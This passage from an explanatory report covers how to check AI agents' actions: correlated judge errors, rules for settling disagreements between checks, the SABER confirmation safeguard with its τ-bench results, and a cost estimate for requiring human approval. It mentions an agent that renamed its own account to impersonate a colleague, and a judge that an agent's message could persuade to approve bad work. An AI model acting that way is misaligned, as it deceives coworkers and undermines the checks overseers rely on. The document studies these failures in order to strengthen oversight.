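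Other studies mostly find correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. If that pattern holds, better judges will make fewer errors, but their errors will overlap more. Advani's classifier and best judge work quite differently, yet their scores correlated at 0.41, and combining them raised the AUROC only from 0.834 to 0.855. None of these studies measured all four kinds of check on the same runs, and *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) still lists as an open question whether an agent system's layers of protection fail independently enough.

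When checks disagree, the company needs a rule for which result to follow. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) lets a rejection by a mechanical check override a judge's approval, "never the reverse". This prevents a judge persuaded by an agent's message from overruling a database comparison, but it also lets a faulty mechanical check block good work. That danger is real if agents write the checks. In *VerifierBench* (2026), all 36 configurations tested were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the wrong rejections analysed came from checks that rejected everything. Before a check can block anything, engineers should confirm that it accepts several different correct results.

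### Stronger checks before irreversible steps

Only a few of an agent's steps change anything outside the conversation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent. A company could check those two actions much more carefully than it could check all 98.

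In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much state-changing steps matter on τ-bench, where these steps made up 14 to 18 percent of the total. They compared each run with a successful one and counted how many more or fewer state-changing calls it made. Each extra or missing call cut the odds of success by 55 to 96 percent, depending on the model and domain. For a run with an 80 percent chance of success, a 55 percent cut in the odds would lower that chance to 64 percent, and a 96 percent cut would lower it to 14 percent. Each extra or missing lookup cut the odds by 1 to 19 percent.

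Part of this contrast arises because τ-bench grades the final database, which a lookup can't change. The count also doesn't reflect what each call did, so the keyboard refund would show no deviation from the correct run, which also contains one refund. The result supports concentrating checks on writes, but it doesn't show that counting writes would catch clean failures.

SABER, the safeguard that Cuadron and colleagues built, works as follows:

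1. The agent proposes a tool call, and a second model decides whether it would change any records. Lookups go ahead without a check.
2. Before a change, the second model reminds the agent of the relevant rules.
3. It describes the proposed change to the customer in plain language and asks for confirmation.
4. The agent makes the call if the customer agrees, and revises its plan if not.

SABER also summarises older parts of the conversation to keep the confirmations from crowding out the task. On a corrected version of τ-bench, it raised success rates in five of six comparisons.

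| Model | Airline: without / with SABER | Retail: without / with SABER |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% / 78.2% | 66.9% / 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% / 82.0% | 81.4% / 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% / 80.3% | 82.3% / 81.0% |

Cuadron and colleagues also tested the reminder and the confirmation separately with Qwen. In the airline domain, each raised success by about 10 points and the two together raised it by about 20, so their benefits added up. In retail, each raised success by about 14 points, but using both raised it by only 11, less than either alone.

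A language model played the customers who confirmed the changes. Real customers may agree without reading, especially if the agent asks often. A confirmation message that named the keyboard and $85 would probably have alerted an attentive customer to the wrong refund. Confirmation would not have stopped the lamp refund made under the old policy, because the customer wanted that refund and the reminder would have repeated the outdated rule.

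Checking an action before it runs matters most when the company can't undo it. Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not take back a payment or an email. The restored agent may even send the payment again, and the payment tool may not recognise the duplicate, because the agent writes the request afresh and may word it differently.

A simple estimate can help decide which steps need a person's approval. If $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong, $r$ the chance that the reviewer notices, $L$ the loss if it goes through and $k$ the cost of the review, approval is worth requiring when

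$$p\,r\,L > k$$

The cost $k$ should include any delay that review adds to actions that are correct. Suppose 2 percent of refunds are wrong, a reviewer catches 60 percent of those, and each review takes two minutes at $50 an hour, or about $1.67. Human approval then pays for itself when a wrong refund would lose more than about $140, and smaller refunds can go through with an automatic check. The same review would be worthwhile for a command that could destroy $100,000 worth of data, even if only one such command in 10,000 were wrong.
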